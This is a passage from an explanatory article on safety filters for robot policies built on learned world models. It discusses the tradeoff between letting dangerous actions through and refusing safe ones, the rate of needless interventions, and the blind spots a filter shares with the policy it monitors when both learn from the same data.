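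The calibration used random pushes, so the 2% may not hold for pushes chosen by a planner. The experiment also covers only one maze and no robot arm. It does show that adding safety labels to the world model's training may change little. It also shows that a second network can recover information the world model discards, though not information the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the pan.

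### Missed failures and needless interventions

A stricter filter threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but rejects more safe ones. Mootz's team measured this tradeoff by varying the share of dangerous actions that the filter may accept.

| Dangerous actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, planner's latent | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
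| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

A more informative latent lets a filter meet a strict safety requirement while rejecting far fewer safe actions. It makes little difference when the requirement is loose, because a filter that may accept one dangerous action in five can be permissive with either latent.

As with alarms, most interventions will be unnecessary if the policy is already careful. If 5 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a filter that catches 98% of these and refuses 16% of the safe ones intervenes about 164 times, and only 5 of those interventions stop a dangerous action. Braking for a third of a second causes little delay, but a robot that brakes every time it tries to reach into a cupboard will never finish its task.

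In the block-pulling tests, the version of UNISafe that also avoids ordinary chance had 20 fewer failures per 1,000 attempts than the standard version, but left 200 more attempts unfinished. A laboratory would prefer it only if it considered one fallen block worse than roughly ten unfinished jobs, and the difference in failures is small enough to be chance. If the robot were handling boiling water instead of blocks, preventing one accident would easily justify ten unfinished jobs. Cao and Bansal defend their own unfinished attempts similarly, arguing that a robot that has backed away can try again, whereas a toppled vase is irreversible.

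### Blind spots shared by the filter and the policy

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous move in 10% of attempts and a filter misses 20% of dangerous moves. If the filter's misses are independent of the policy's mistakes, 2% of attempts end in failure. But if the policy and the filter learned from the same recordings, and none of these includes a wet mug, the filter may miss exactly the moves the policy gets wrong. The failure rate could then stay close to 10%, even though the filter did well in tests on other hazards.

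In the maze, for example, the planner and the filter both read a latent that omits the block, so the planner steers into the block and the filter does not intervene. Similarly, with M&M's bags, supervision by a model of Skittles bags cannot correct a movement that is dangerous because of the paper's stiffness.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the filter on different data from the policy. The Skittles policy learned only from sealed bags, while its filter learned from 150 real spills and 1,000 random movements. Failures are the most important data for training a filter, although they are useless as demonstrations for a policy trained by imitation. Even shared data can be enough if it includes labelled failures. In the block-pulling experiment, all the recordings came from the policy that the filter later supervised, and UNISafe still halved the policy's failures.

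Three methods partly address hazards that are missing from all the training data. UNISafe avoids unfamiliar situations, which works as long as its networks' predictions disagree in those situations. Comparing predictions with new images also catches errors that all the networks share, but only after the first wrong prediction. Force and speed limits need no learned model, but they protect people's hands better than they protect fragile objects such as glasses.

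None of these experiments compared how often a filter misses mistakes by the policy it monitors with how often it misses other hazards of the same kind. That comparison would show how much of the filter's measured accuracy remains when the policy makes a mistake. It would require many recorded failures of the deployed policy, which take a long time to collect if the policy is good.
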